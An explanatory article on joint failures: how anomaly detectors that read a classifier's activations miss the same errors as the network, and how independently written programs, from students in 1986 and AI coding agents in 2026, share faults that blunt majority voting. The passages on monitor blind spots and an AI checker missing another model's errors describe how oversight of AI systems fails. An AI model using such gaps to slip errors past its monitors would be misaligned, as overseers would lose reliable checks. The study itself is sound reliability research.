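# Shared failures between a neural network and the anomaly detector that reads its activations

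## A network, its activations and the detector that reads them

A neural network classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even an input that resembles nothing in its training data. A network trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle will label a picture of a house number as an animal or a vehicle, sometimes with near-total confidence. Engineers who put such networks into cars, hospitals or factories often add a detector, which scores each input for unfamiliarity or likely error and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The system can then withhold the answer, switch to a safer action or pass the case to a person.

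Many anomaly detectors use the activations of the network they monitor, which are the thousands of intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. A detector can compare these with the activations that ordinary training inputs produced. This takes little computation and needs no second model, but it can make the detector fail on the same inputs as the network. If the activations for a strange image happen to match those for a familiar one, the network will give the same answer it gives for the familiar image, and the detector will not flag the error. This is called a joint failure. Software engineers found a related problem in the 1980s, when they discovered that independently written programs share faults.

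### From pixels to class scores

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, frog, ship and truck. Each image enters the network as 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, computes weighted sums of them using weights learned in training, applies a simple non-linear function and passes on the result. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that early layers hold the raw detail of the image and later ones hold something closer to an interpretation of it.

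The activations of the last layer before the output serve as the network's summary of the input, and researchers call them its features. ResNet-18, a common image network, has 512 of them. Write h for this list of 512 numbers. The output layer turns h into one number per class, the logit:

z(c) = w(c) · h + b(c)

Here w(c) is a list of 512 weights belonging to class c, and b(c) is a constant. A large logit for "frog" means that the features point in the direction that training associated with frogs. The softmax function then converts the ten logits into ten positive numbers that add up to 1:

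p(c) = exp(z(c)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(10))]

The network's answer is the class with the largest p(c).

A detector can attach to the raw image, to any layer in between, or to the output. The two most common families attach near the end. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) splits a classifier into a feature extractor followed by a classification layer. One family of detectors reads the extractor's output (the features), and the other reads the classification layer's output (the logits). The logits depend only on the features, so two images with identical features get identical logits and the same answer. Every detector that reads only features or logits also gives them the same score, which is why the loss of information known as feature collapse is so damaging.

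### Four scores

In all four scores below, a higher value means a more familiar input.

The simplest is the maximum softmax probability, the largest of the ten values p(c):

s(x) = max p(c)

The highest probability a network assigns to any class drops when the network spreads its probability over several classes. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed this score as a baseline and acknowledged that it is a poor literal measure of confidence. Their CIFAR-10 network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 80%, and their handwritten-digit network gave its answers on random noise an average of 91%. The score still works to a degree because correct answers on familiar inputs tend to get even higher probabilities.

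Softmax discards part of what the logits contain. Add 5 to every logit and no probability changes. With three classes, the logits (10, 2, 1) and (5, −3, −4) both give the first class a probability of 99.95%. Yet the overall level of the logits is informative, since training tends to push it up on familiar inputs. The energy score keeps that level:

s(x) = −E(x) = log [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(10))]

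It comes to about 10 for the first set of logits and about 5 for the second. (The full formula has a temperature parameter, set to 1 here.) *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example with two real images, one from CIFAR-10 and one from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. A CIFAR-10 network gave them top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. New detectors still build on energy. One defect of energy is that some classes get larger logits on all familiar data, whatever the evidence in a particular image. *TriScore* (2026) corrects this by subtracting each class's average logit before computing the energy.

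The Mahalanobis score goes back one step, to the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, average the features of all training images in a class to get a centre μ(c), and compute one matrix S, shared by all classes, that records how features ordinarily vary around their centres. The score is the negative squared distance to the closest centre, measured in units of that ordinary variation:

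s(x) = max over c of −(h − μ(c))ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ(c))

Suppose that features typically vary by 3 along one direction and by 0.5 along another, and that the two are uncorrelated. A deviation of 3 then adds 1 to the squared distance if it is along the first direction and 36 if it is along the second. Lee and colleagues also compute the score at earlier layers and combine the results, which often helps.

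The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a cloud of a particular (Gaussian) shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption statistically and rejected it, and their own score does without it. They scale every feature list to length 1, store the scaled features of the whole training set, and measure the distance from a new input to its k-th closest stored neighbour:

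s(x) = −‖h/‖h‖ − n(k)‖

where n(k) is that neighbour. For CIFAR-10 they used k = 50, so an input counts as familiar if at least fifty training images have features close to its own.

### Thresholds, misses and AUROC

A detector compares the score s(x) with a threshold τ and raises an alarm when s(x) falls below τ. Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both choose τ from familiar data alone, typically so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. This sets the rate of false alarms (alarms on familiar inputs) at 5%, but it doesn't set the rate of misses (unfamiliar inputs that pass). Raising τ reduces misses but causes more false alarms.

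(There is a trap in the vocabulary. This literature usually calls familiar inputs "positive", so the common measure "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", or FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses. It is not a false-alarm rate.)

When the detector wrongly flags five per cent of familiar inputs, the share of its alarms that are false depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar and the detector misses 29 of them. It then raises 71 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about seven in eight alarms are false.

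AUROC avoids the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 (or 50%) is chance and 1 is perfect. It is convenient for comparing detectors, but it averages over thresholds nobody would use. Sun and colleagues compared all four scores on one CIFAR-10 network, with five collections of unfamiliar images:

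| Score | Reads | Average misses at 5% false alarms | Average AUROC | Misses on house numbers | Misses on scenes (Places365) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Logits | 57.7% | 90.9% | 59.7% | 62.5% |
| Energy | Logits | 38.0% | 93.1% | 54.4% | 42.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features | 37.9% | 86.5% | 9.2% | 83.5% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Features | 29.2% | 94.6% | 28.0% | 47.8% |

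Energy and Mahalanobis distance miss almost the same share of anomalous inputs on average, but their AUROCs differ by more than six points. The Mahalanobis detector's miss rate also varies widely by type of image. It catches nearly all the house numbers but misses five out of six scenes.

Those images were small, and most were obviously unfamiliar. In September 2026, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues published a much harder test in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They picked out 655 validation images from ImageNet-1k, the standard thousand-class collection, whose true subject belongs to none of the classes. One shows a Denison barb, a fish that the original annotators had labelled "electric ray". The team ran 21 detectors on eight supervised networks. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the best pairing of detector and network still accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar ones. Its detector was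 a refinement of Mahalanobis distance, and detectors from that family did best on six of the eight networks. These images had already fooled human annotators, so the figure applies to unfamiliar images that are easily mistaken for a familiar class, not to unfamiliar images in general. But a deployed classifier will presumably have most trouble with images like these.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

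So far, a "miss" has meant that the detector fails to flag an unfamiliar input. Operators usually care about a different kind of miss, in which the detector fails to flag a wrong answer from the network. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting wrong answers as separate problems from the start. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that only detecting wrong answers is the real job of a safety monitor, and that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a stand-in for it.

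They illustrate the gap with a ResNet-34 network and CIFAR-10 photographs at increasing brightness. The most heavily brightened photograph of a cat is far from anything in the training set, but the network still labels it "cat", so an alarm would reject a correct answer. The network misclassifies an unaltered photograph of a frog, although the photograph comes from the same source as the training images. A detector of unfamiliar inputs should not flag the frog, so it would miss the error.

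Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs by giving it the true labels, familiar or unfamiliar, for 27 test collections. Such a detector is best suited to unfamiliar images that come entirely from new classes, but even then it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests. All of those missed errors were on familiar images. The detector missed more under altered conditions or deliberate attacks.

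The scores suit different targets. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran 21 detectors on 56 differently trained versions of the same ImageNet architecture. At separating the network's wrong answers from its right ones on familiar images, maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 84.75%, nearest-neighbour distance 63.15%, and GRAM, a detector that compares statistics of activations across many layers, 50.03%, which is about chance. All three scored between 89% and 91% at telling correctly classified familiar images from unfamiliar ones. When the network had misclassified the familiar images, softmax's score fell to 67.70% and GRAM's did not change. Softmax tends to group misclassified familiar images with unfamiliar ones, which is a flaw when detecting unfamiliar inputs but useful when detecting errors.

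Researchers have mostly studied these targets separately. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) counts four fields working on failure detection, each with its own measures and baselines, and criticizes the assumption that errors come only from new classes. One remedy is to score familiarity and confidence in the label separately, each with its own threshold, and to accept an answer only if both scores pass. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026), this made classifiers substantially more reliable than a single score did. The familiarity score helped a lot when the unfamiliar inputs were very different from the training data, but only a little when they were similar.

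### Counting joint failures

A joint failure concerns the second target because it requires the network to be wrong, whatever the detector was designed to catch. Testing whether the network and detector fail together more often than expected by chance requires both outcomes for each input. The counts below are for 1,000 unfamiliar inputs that still belong to known classes, such as brightened photographs. They are illustrative, but an error rate of 40% is realistic. In Guérin and colleagues' example, the accuracy of a ResNet-34 network fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at successive brightness levels.

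| | Detector silent | Detector raises alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network wrong | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Network right | 40 | 560 | 600 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The network is wrong on 40% of the inputs, and the detector raises no alarm on 20%. If the two were independent, both would happen on 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of the inputs, or 80, but the table shows 160. A safety case that multiplied the two rates would understate the rate of undetected errors by half.

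The conditional miss rate, the share of the network's errors that the detector fails to flag, is 160/400 = 40%. The detector misses only 40/600 = 6.7% of the inputs that the network gets right. A vendor could truthfully advertise that this detector catches 80% of unfamiliar inputs, even though it catches only 60% of those that lead to an error. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to software that one AI model writes and another checks. The rate of undetected flaws equals the producer's error rate times the checker's miss rate on the producer's *own* errors, which is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% for this network and detector. The paper also recommends a separate estimate for each type of fault, since a checker can be independent of a producer on one type and correlated with it on another.

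The correlation coefficient for a table like this one is

φ = (160 × 560 − 240 × 40) / √(400 × 600 × 200 × 800) ≈ 0.41

A coefficient of zero would mean independence. With 400 errors and 200 silences, the maximum is about 0.61, which φ would reach in the worst case, where every silence coincides with an error. Because this maximum varies with the number of silences, φ is awkward to compare across detectors with different thresholds, and the conditional miss rate is easier to interpret.

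The word "correlated" also conflates two questions. One is whether the detector is silent more often on wrong answers than on right ones. In the table, its rate of silence is six times as high on wrong answers. A useful error detector has a lower rate of silence on wrong answers than on right ones. For example, another detector might also be silent on 200 of the 1,000 inputs, but on 40 wrong answers and 160 right ones. Its joint failures would be half the number that independence predicts, and φ would be about −0.20.

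The improved figures don't show whether the network's remaining undetected errors and the detector's failure to flag them share a cause. All 40 remaining joint failures might be overexposed white trucks whose features coincide with those of aeroplanes. One flaw in the features would then produce both the wrong label and the missing alarm, even though the correlation would be negative. Conversely, some images may be hard for any model, and they can push φ above zero even for a detector that shares no activations with the network. Counts alone cannot distinguish these cases, so a comparison with a detector that reads something other than the network's activations is needed.

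A network has no correct label to give for an input from a class it never learned, such as an aeroplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, the example Li, Lu and colleagues use. Every answer is wrong, so the "network right" row of the table is empty and φ is undefined (zero divided by zero). Every miss by the detector is then a joint failure, so the 64.4% miss rate that Rozumnyi and colleagues measured is also a joint-failure rate, and there is no miss rate on correctly classified inputs to compare it with.

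Adding familiar images fills the empty row, but the coefficient still doesn't measure how many misses come from shared features. Suppose the detector is silent on 200 of 1,000 images of new classes, and on 950 of 1,000 familiar images that the network gets right. Then φ ≈ −0.76, whether none or all of the 200 misses came from shared features.

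## The Knight–Leveson experiment and its repetition with coding agents

Software engineers were counting joint failures decades before anyone attached a detector to a neural network. They had borrowed the idea of running three copies side by side and taking a vote from hardware, where if one computer breaks, the other two outvote it. Three copies of a program are less useful, because they all contain the same mistakes. In the late 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program from one specification. All N versions process every input, and a voter passes on the majority's answer.

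By the mid-1980s, two-version forms of the method were in use. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if the programs disagreed. Swedish State Railways ran a pair of programs in the Gothenburg area that turned the signals red when they disagreed. Some advocates also expected savings, because with voting each version would need less testing. One suggestion was to order versions by post from hobbyist programmers.

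The expected gain depends on the versions failing independently. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, independent failures would make at least two of them fail together on about three inputs in a million:

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3 × 0.001² = 0.000003

Even a few shared failures make the trio much less reliable. Suppose each version still fails on 1,000 inputs per million, but ten of those inputs are the same for all three. The trio then fails on about 13 inputs per million instead of 3, even though 99% of each version's failures are independent of the others'.

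### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Earlier experiments had found shared faults, but *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the first one designed to test independence. Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to students in graduate and final-year computer science classes, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine. Each student wrote a complete program in Pascal. The experimenters told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and answered questions only by email to avoid giving hints in conversation.

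The task came from an aerospace company. A program receives up to 100 radar echoes, given as points in a plane, and a long list of parameters. It then decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. To do this, it checks fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the results according to rules in the input. Each run produces 241 true-or-false values, including intermediate results. Knight and Leveson recorded a failure if any of these values was wrong or if the program crashed.

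Each student got fifteen worked examples for debugging. The finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Each program got a different set of cases, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them. The students also had to use a supplied function for comparing real numbers, so that harmless rounding differences would not count as failures.

Knight and Leveson checked the outputs of the 27 versions against a twenty-eighth program, which came from an earlier experiment at the Research Triangle Institute and had run several million test cases there. This program could in principle have shared a fault with all 27 versions, but that could only have hidden joint failures, so the result would have understated how often they occurred.

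Fifteen computers ran all the programs on one million random inputs between May and September 1984. Each input represented an unusual radar event. Knight and Leveson estimated that if such an event occurred every ten minutes, a million of them would represent about twenty years of operation.

Taken one at a time, the programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times, and the average was about 700 failures. (Most of the students had underestimated their own programs.) But on 1,255 inputs two or more versions failed together:

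| Versions failing on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

Chance alone would produce some of these coincidences. To find out how many, take each version's failure rate p(i), its number of failures divided by a million, and assume independence. The probability that no version fails on a given input is

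P(none) = (1 − p(1)) × … × (1 − p(27)) ≈ 0.981165

The probability that exactly one fails is

P(one) = P(none) × [p(1)/(1 − p(1)) + … + p(27)/(1 − p(27))] ≈ 0.018708

What remains is the probability that two or more fail:

P(more) = 1 − P(none) − P(one) ≈ 0.000127

So independence predicts about 127 coincidences in a million inputs, and the experiment produced ten times as many. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that recomputed the figure from the same failure counts, also arrived at 127. Knight and Leveson expressed the gap as a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the observed count and the expected one:

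z = (1,255 − n·P(more)) / √(n·P(more)·(1 − P(more))) = 100.51

with n = 1,000,000. (Their z implies an expectation closer to 126, presumably because of rounding.) Anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. As Shape of Code points out, the normal approximation behind this formula is shaky for very small probabilities, but with a gap of this size it makes no difference.

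The failures of some pairs of programs were far more dependent than one would infer from the total. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, California, failed on 936. If these failures were independent, the expected overlap would be about 0.3 inputs, but version 20 failed on all 323 inputs where version 8 failed.

### Shared faults and shared failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. In one shared fault, four programmers compared the cosines of angles where the specification requires comparing the angles themselves. This shortcut is valid in exact arithmetic, but the cosine hardly changes near 0 and 180 degrees (the cosine of 179 degrees is −0.99985 and that of 180 degrees is −1), so two different angles can look equal at limited precision. This fault caused each of the four programs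 to fail between 71 and 206 times.

Another fault involved testing whether three points lie on a straight line. One way to do this is to measure the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 0 degrees, with the other two points on the same side, or 180 degrees, with the measured point between them. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one of their programs failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

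The two examples behaved very differently. Although four programs contained the cosine fault, it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times in a million. A shared fault is evidently neither sufficient nor necessary for shared failures. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures back to the program text. In some cases programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggested that parts of the problem were harder than others. In other cases seemingly unrelated errors still produced correlated failures, which they attributed to special cases in the input space that cause trouble at several points in the solution at once.

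That second pattern makes coincident failures harder to prevent, because reviewing the programs for common mistakes would not reveal it. Brilliant and colleagues thought that minor changes in how the programmers worked would make little difference. There had been a hint of this in the original experiment, when the students gave surprisingly similar answers to a questionnaire about which parts of the task they had found hardest.

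### The critics and the reply

The strongest criticism came from Avizienis, at UCLA, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom process rather than true N-version programming, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while those in one of Kelly's experiments failed on 27%. They conceded that Kelly's 100 inputs might have been chosen for difficulty, which weakens the comparison. Still, these failure rates give little reason to think the 1986 programs were unusually bad.

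Joseph also objected that 200 acceptance cases were far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedure was inadequate for life-critical systems, but the students had tested their own programs first, and the 200 cases only screened out versions unfit for the experiment. More testing might not have helped much. Timothy Shimeall and Leveson had found, in a separate study with eight versions of a program, that extensive testing was unlikely to uncover the faults behind correlated failures. A plausible reason is that people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

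The critics also had a competing result from UCLA, where six two-person teams had written a flight-control program in six languages. The 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair, and the five that later testing found included one more. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA group had counted faults and never tested independence, which is a property of failures. Given what the fault analysis found about unrelated errors, this reply seems right. They added that a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, in which Kelly himself took part, had also rejected independence.

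Joseph objected to the scoring because a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority of versions make the *same* mistake, since a voter can detect when wrong versions disagree. Knight and Leveson answered that a system which produces no output has also failed. Otherwise one could make any program perfectly reliable by having it abort on every run. Their answer settles the question for a system that must keep working, but not for one with a safe fallback, such as the Gothenburg signals, where a visible disagreement is useful.

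Critics also objected that the task was small and that the programmers were students. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long, while the interceptor specification was six. Knight and Leveson attributed the difference to the algorithms and data structures that the UCLA document prescribed, which left its programmers less room to differ. The critics had also used students. Faults made by one Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience caused failures that correlated with failures in the program of a Virginia student who had none.

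One of the later reservations that holds up best comes from Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) and concerns the logic of the interceptor task. Each condition combines many small geometrical tests with a logical OR, so it is true if any group of points satisfies it. A program can therefore misjudge one group without affecting the output if another group makes the condition true. The error reaches the output only when all the other groups fail the test. Whether they fail depends on the input, so the same inputs expose errors in different programs. Bishop estimated that this masking could by itself multiply coincident failures by ten or a hundred, which would make the interceptor task something of a worst case. The tenfold excess found in 1986 is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect in other software.

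The effect can still occur elsewhere. NASA's 20 programs processed inertial-guidance data, a task with little scope for masking, yet according to Bishop a three-version vote reduced the failure rate only fourfold on average, mainly because the programmers had misunderstood the specification and the problem. A later flight-control project at the University of Iowa and Rockwell followed the stricter process that the critics had recommended. After its first acceptance test, voting reduced failures about thirteenfold, and no fault appeared in more than two of the twelve versions. This supports the critics' argument about process, since the better programs had fewer faults in common, but it does not show that their failures were independent.

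### Several versions or one good one

Knight and Leveson concluded that calculations based on independence would overstate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the technique was useless. They report an average failure rate of 0.00004 for groups of three versions, or about 40 failures per million inputs, compared with about 700 for a single version. Voting thus reduced failures by a factor of about 18. If the versions had failed independently, there would have been roughly one failure per million inputs, a reduction by a factor of more than 600.

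An eighteenfold reduction may still be worth having. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that diverse versions running in parallel are significantly more reliable than the best single program, and cost-effective in the long run, especially where failure is expensive. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, also read the known experiments as confirming that diverse software is more reliable on average than a single version. But the benefit varied widely between triples in the NASA experiment. Depending on the operating mode, 60% to 80% of triples masked every failure, while some others improved on a single version by 20% or less.

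The case against Hatton is mostly about money. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) cites Lui Sha's 2001 work on whether a project with a fixed budget should spend it all on one program or divide it among three that vote. Sha almost always favored the single program. Hatton's conclusion and Sha's can both be right, because three finished programs may beat one even if the money for the second and third would have done more good if spent on the first. The better choice depends on how much an extra month of work improves the reliability of an already good program, and neither the 1986 experiment nor its successors at universities measured that.

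### The same task for coding agents

By 2026 the budget argument was much weaker, because AI coding agents, which combine a language model with tools for writing and running programs, could produce a version of a small program cheaply and without a human team. In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the interceptor task to such agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. The researchers kept the original specification word for word, along with the fifteen worked examples, the 200-case acceptance test, the million random inputs and the rule that one wrong value out of 241 is a failure. They wrote a new reference program in Python and checked it with 82 tests.

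In the repetition, the programmers were 23 language models running in five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode). Each model attempted one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed the acceptance test. Most of the other 21 did not produce a usable file, and four gave wrong answers in the test.

More than half of the admitted programs, 27 of 48, made no mistake in a million inputs. The mean was 387 failures, and the worst program had 10,469. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, where independence predicted 115 (z = 29.20). Separate calculations for each language gave a much larger excess:

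| Versions | Number | Expected coincidences | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All languages | 48 | 115.36 | 429 |
| Python | 18 | 23.97 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 4.91 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 | 2.70 | 419 |

The pooled excess of 3.7 times is misleadingly low compared with the tenfold excess of 1986, for two reasons. One very poor program failed so often that it accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. And an input adds only one to the observed count, whether two versions fail on it or twenty.

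Ron and colleagues computed the correlation coefficient φ for the 210 pairs of programs in which both failed at least once. In 121 of these pairs φ was 1, meaning that the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In 87 of the 121, the programs came from different agent systems.

The main cause was one geometry problem. Two of the fifteen conditions require the smallest circle that contains three given points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, and the circle through the points has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would report that the points do not fit in a circle of radius 6, though they do. Ron and colleagues ascribe most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but that description fits this error badly, because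 the specification was hard here but not ambiguous. They did find an ambiguity in two other conditions, about which of two complementary angles to compare, but it caused far fewer failures.

### What voting achieved

Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for triples, and 11,844 triples (68%) never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They call these results the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

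The improvement is real. Ron and colleagues do not break the totals down by shared failures, but one simple pattern reproduces them exactly. Suppose that 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, and that two others both fail on ten different inputs, which makes 429 coincidences. A triple fails on the 419 inputs whenever at least two of its members are among the 18, which is true of 5,406 triples. Another 46 triples contain both of the other two programs and fail on the ten inputs. The remaining 11,844 of the 17,296 triples have no shared failures. The mean over all triples is then 130.99 failures, which matches the published figure.

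On this reading, voting did nothing about the shared failures. A triple with two affected members failed on all 419 inputs, just as most of the affected programs did alone. The gain came from removing failures that programs did not share. The worst program's 10,469 failures shrank to at most 419 in any triple. Independence would have reduced the failures far more, as it would have in 1986:

| Mean failures per million inputs | One version | Three-way vote | Three-way vote if independent |
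|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, students | about 700 | about 40 | about 1 |
| Ron and colleagues, coding agents | 387 | 131 | about 0.3 |

The agents' programs were individually better than the students' and gained less from voting, a factor of three instead of 18. This comparison is limited because each row describes one collection of programs for one task. The models also learned from overlapping training data, which Ron and colleagues list as a possible source of shared errors. The results also give some support to the old argument for using one good version. None of the eleven admitted programs from Codex failed even once, so any one of them would have done better than the average triple. However, the acceptance test could not have singled them out, since all 48 programs had passed it.

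### Twelve models on 224 problems

A single task with a well-known trap in its geometry can't show how far language models share mistakes in general. For *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve language models attempt 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt and five attempts at each combination. They excluded the roughly 41% of programs that did not pass three basic tests. They ran the rest on a larger set of tests, which averaged ten ordinary tests and about twenty edge cases per problem.

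For every pair of programs, Nogueira and colleagues compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected if each program's failures were scattered at random over the tests. The excess averaged 2.04 standard deviations on ordinary tests, where about two thirds of pairs departed significantly from independence, and 3.39 on edge cases. Programs from the same model had more similar failures than programs from different models. Programming language had less effect, and prompt style had almost none, even when the prompt asked for an unconventional solution.

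They also proposed a measure of how much of the benefit promised by independence a vote delivers, which they call redundancy effectiveness. Here reliability means the share of problems on which a program, or a group of programs under majority vote, passes every test:

effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability of one version) / (reliability if failures were independent − average reliability of one version)

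An effectiveness of 1 would mean that voting improves reliability as much as it would if failures were independent, and 0 would mean that it adds nothing. The average program had a reliability of 0.88. Voting raised this to 0.90 with three versions and 0.91 with five. If failures had been independent, five versions would have reached about 0.95. The effectiveness was 0.43 for three versions and 0.44 for five, so the two extra versions barely narrowed the gap between actual voting and voting with independent failures.

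Groups drawn from a single model were less effective, scoring 0.27 for three versions and 0.24 for five. The most effective pairing of models, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.59 and 0.69, and its failures were also the least correlated. This suggests that choosing versions for their differences can make a group more effective. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-OSS, scored 0.97, and GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98.

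Like the 1986 calculation, these figures are weakened by the assumption that every input is equally likely to make a given program fail. Nogueira and colleagues separated edge cases from ordinary tests for this reason, but tests within each group can still differ in difficulty. Part of the measured dependence may come from these differences alone, as with images that are hard for any model.

They also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand and found shared mistakes that the counts had not shown. One problem was to work out how values on a grid connect. Thirty-four partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, so their test results looked diverse. But most of them made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Small differences between the programs determined which tests exposed the mistake.

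## Why separately built parts fail on the same inputs

The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately, yet their programs failed together about ten times as often as independence predicts. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) used a general model to show that programs can fail together this way without any copying or contact, simply because some inputs are harder than others.

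They illustrate the idea with coins. Toss two coins under one of two conditions, chosen at random. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under the other with probability 0.6. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, so independence would predict two tails in 25% of tosses. The actual rate is

0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26

Both coins respond to the same condition, though neither affects the other. If one lands tails, the condition that favours tails is a little more likely to hold, so the other coin is also a little more likely to land tails. In software, the programs correspond to the coins and the input to the condition.

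### The difficulty of an input

Eckhardt and Lee treat writing a program as a random draw. A development process (a specification, a kind of programmer, a set of methods) could produce many different programs, each with some probability. The difficulty θ(x) of an input x is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on x. If 300 of every 1,000 such programs would fail on an input, its difficulty is 0.3.

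Now draw two programs separately and give both the same input x. Each fails with probability θ(x), and the draws are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the programs will meet in use gives E[θ²], where E stands for the average. The variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])², so

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If the programs failed independently, the joint failure rate would be (E[θ])², without the variance term. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that occur are equally difficult. Any variation in difficulty therefore raises the joint failure rate above (E[θ])², even though the two programs were built separately.

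Suppose that 90% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.01 and the other 10% have a difficulty of 0.3. An average program then fails at a rate of

E[θ] = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.039

Independence predicts a joint failure rate of 0.039² ≈ 0.0015, but the true rate is

E[θ²] = 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.3² ≈ 0.0091

which is six times higher. About 99% of the joint failures occur on the hard tenth of the inputs. Once one program has failed, the probability that the input is a hard one rises from 10% to 77%, and the other program's probability of failure rises from 3.9% to 23%.

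Better programming does not necessarily reduce this factor of six. If every difficulty falls to a tenth, the joint failure rate and the rate predicted by independence both fall to a hundredth, so the factor stays at six. If the developers instead eliminate all failures on the easy inputs and none on the hard ones, the joint rate falls only from 0.0091 to 0.0090, while the predicted rate falls to 0.0009, making the factor ten. A low failure rate is therefore not evidence of independence. Conversely, programs with a high failure rate can fail independently, as they would if each failed with probability 0.4 on every input.

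Shared failures also make majority voting less reliable. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that fail on about 2 inputs in 10,000 on average, with no input causing more than a tenth of them to fail. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five programs if failures were independent, but seventeen under their model. On any input that causes more than half of a population to fail, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

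The model explains why joint failures should be expected, but it can't give their rate for a real project. As Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out, measuring θ(x) would take a large number of separately developed programs. The result is also an average over all the pairs that a process might produce, and some of those pairs never fail together. For two finished programs A and B, nothing is random except the choice of input, and Littlewood and colleagues give a formula of the same form:

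P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(A fails, B fails)

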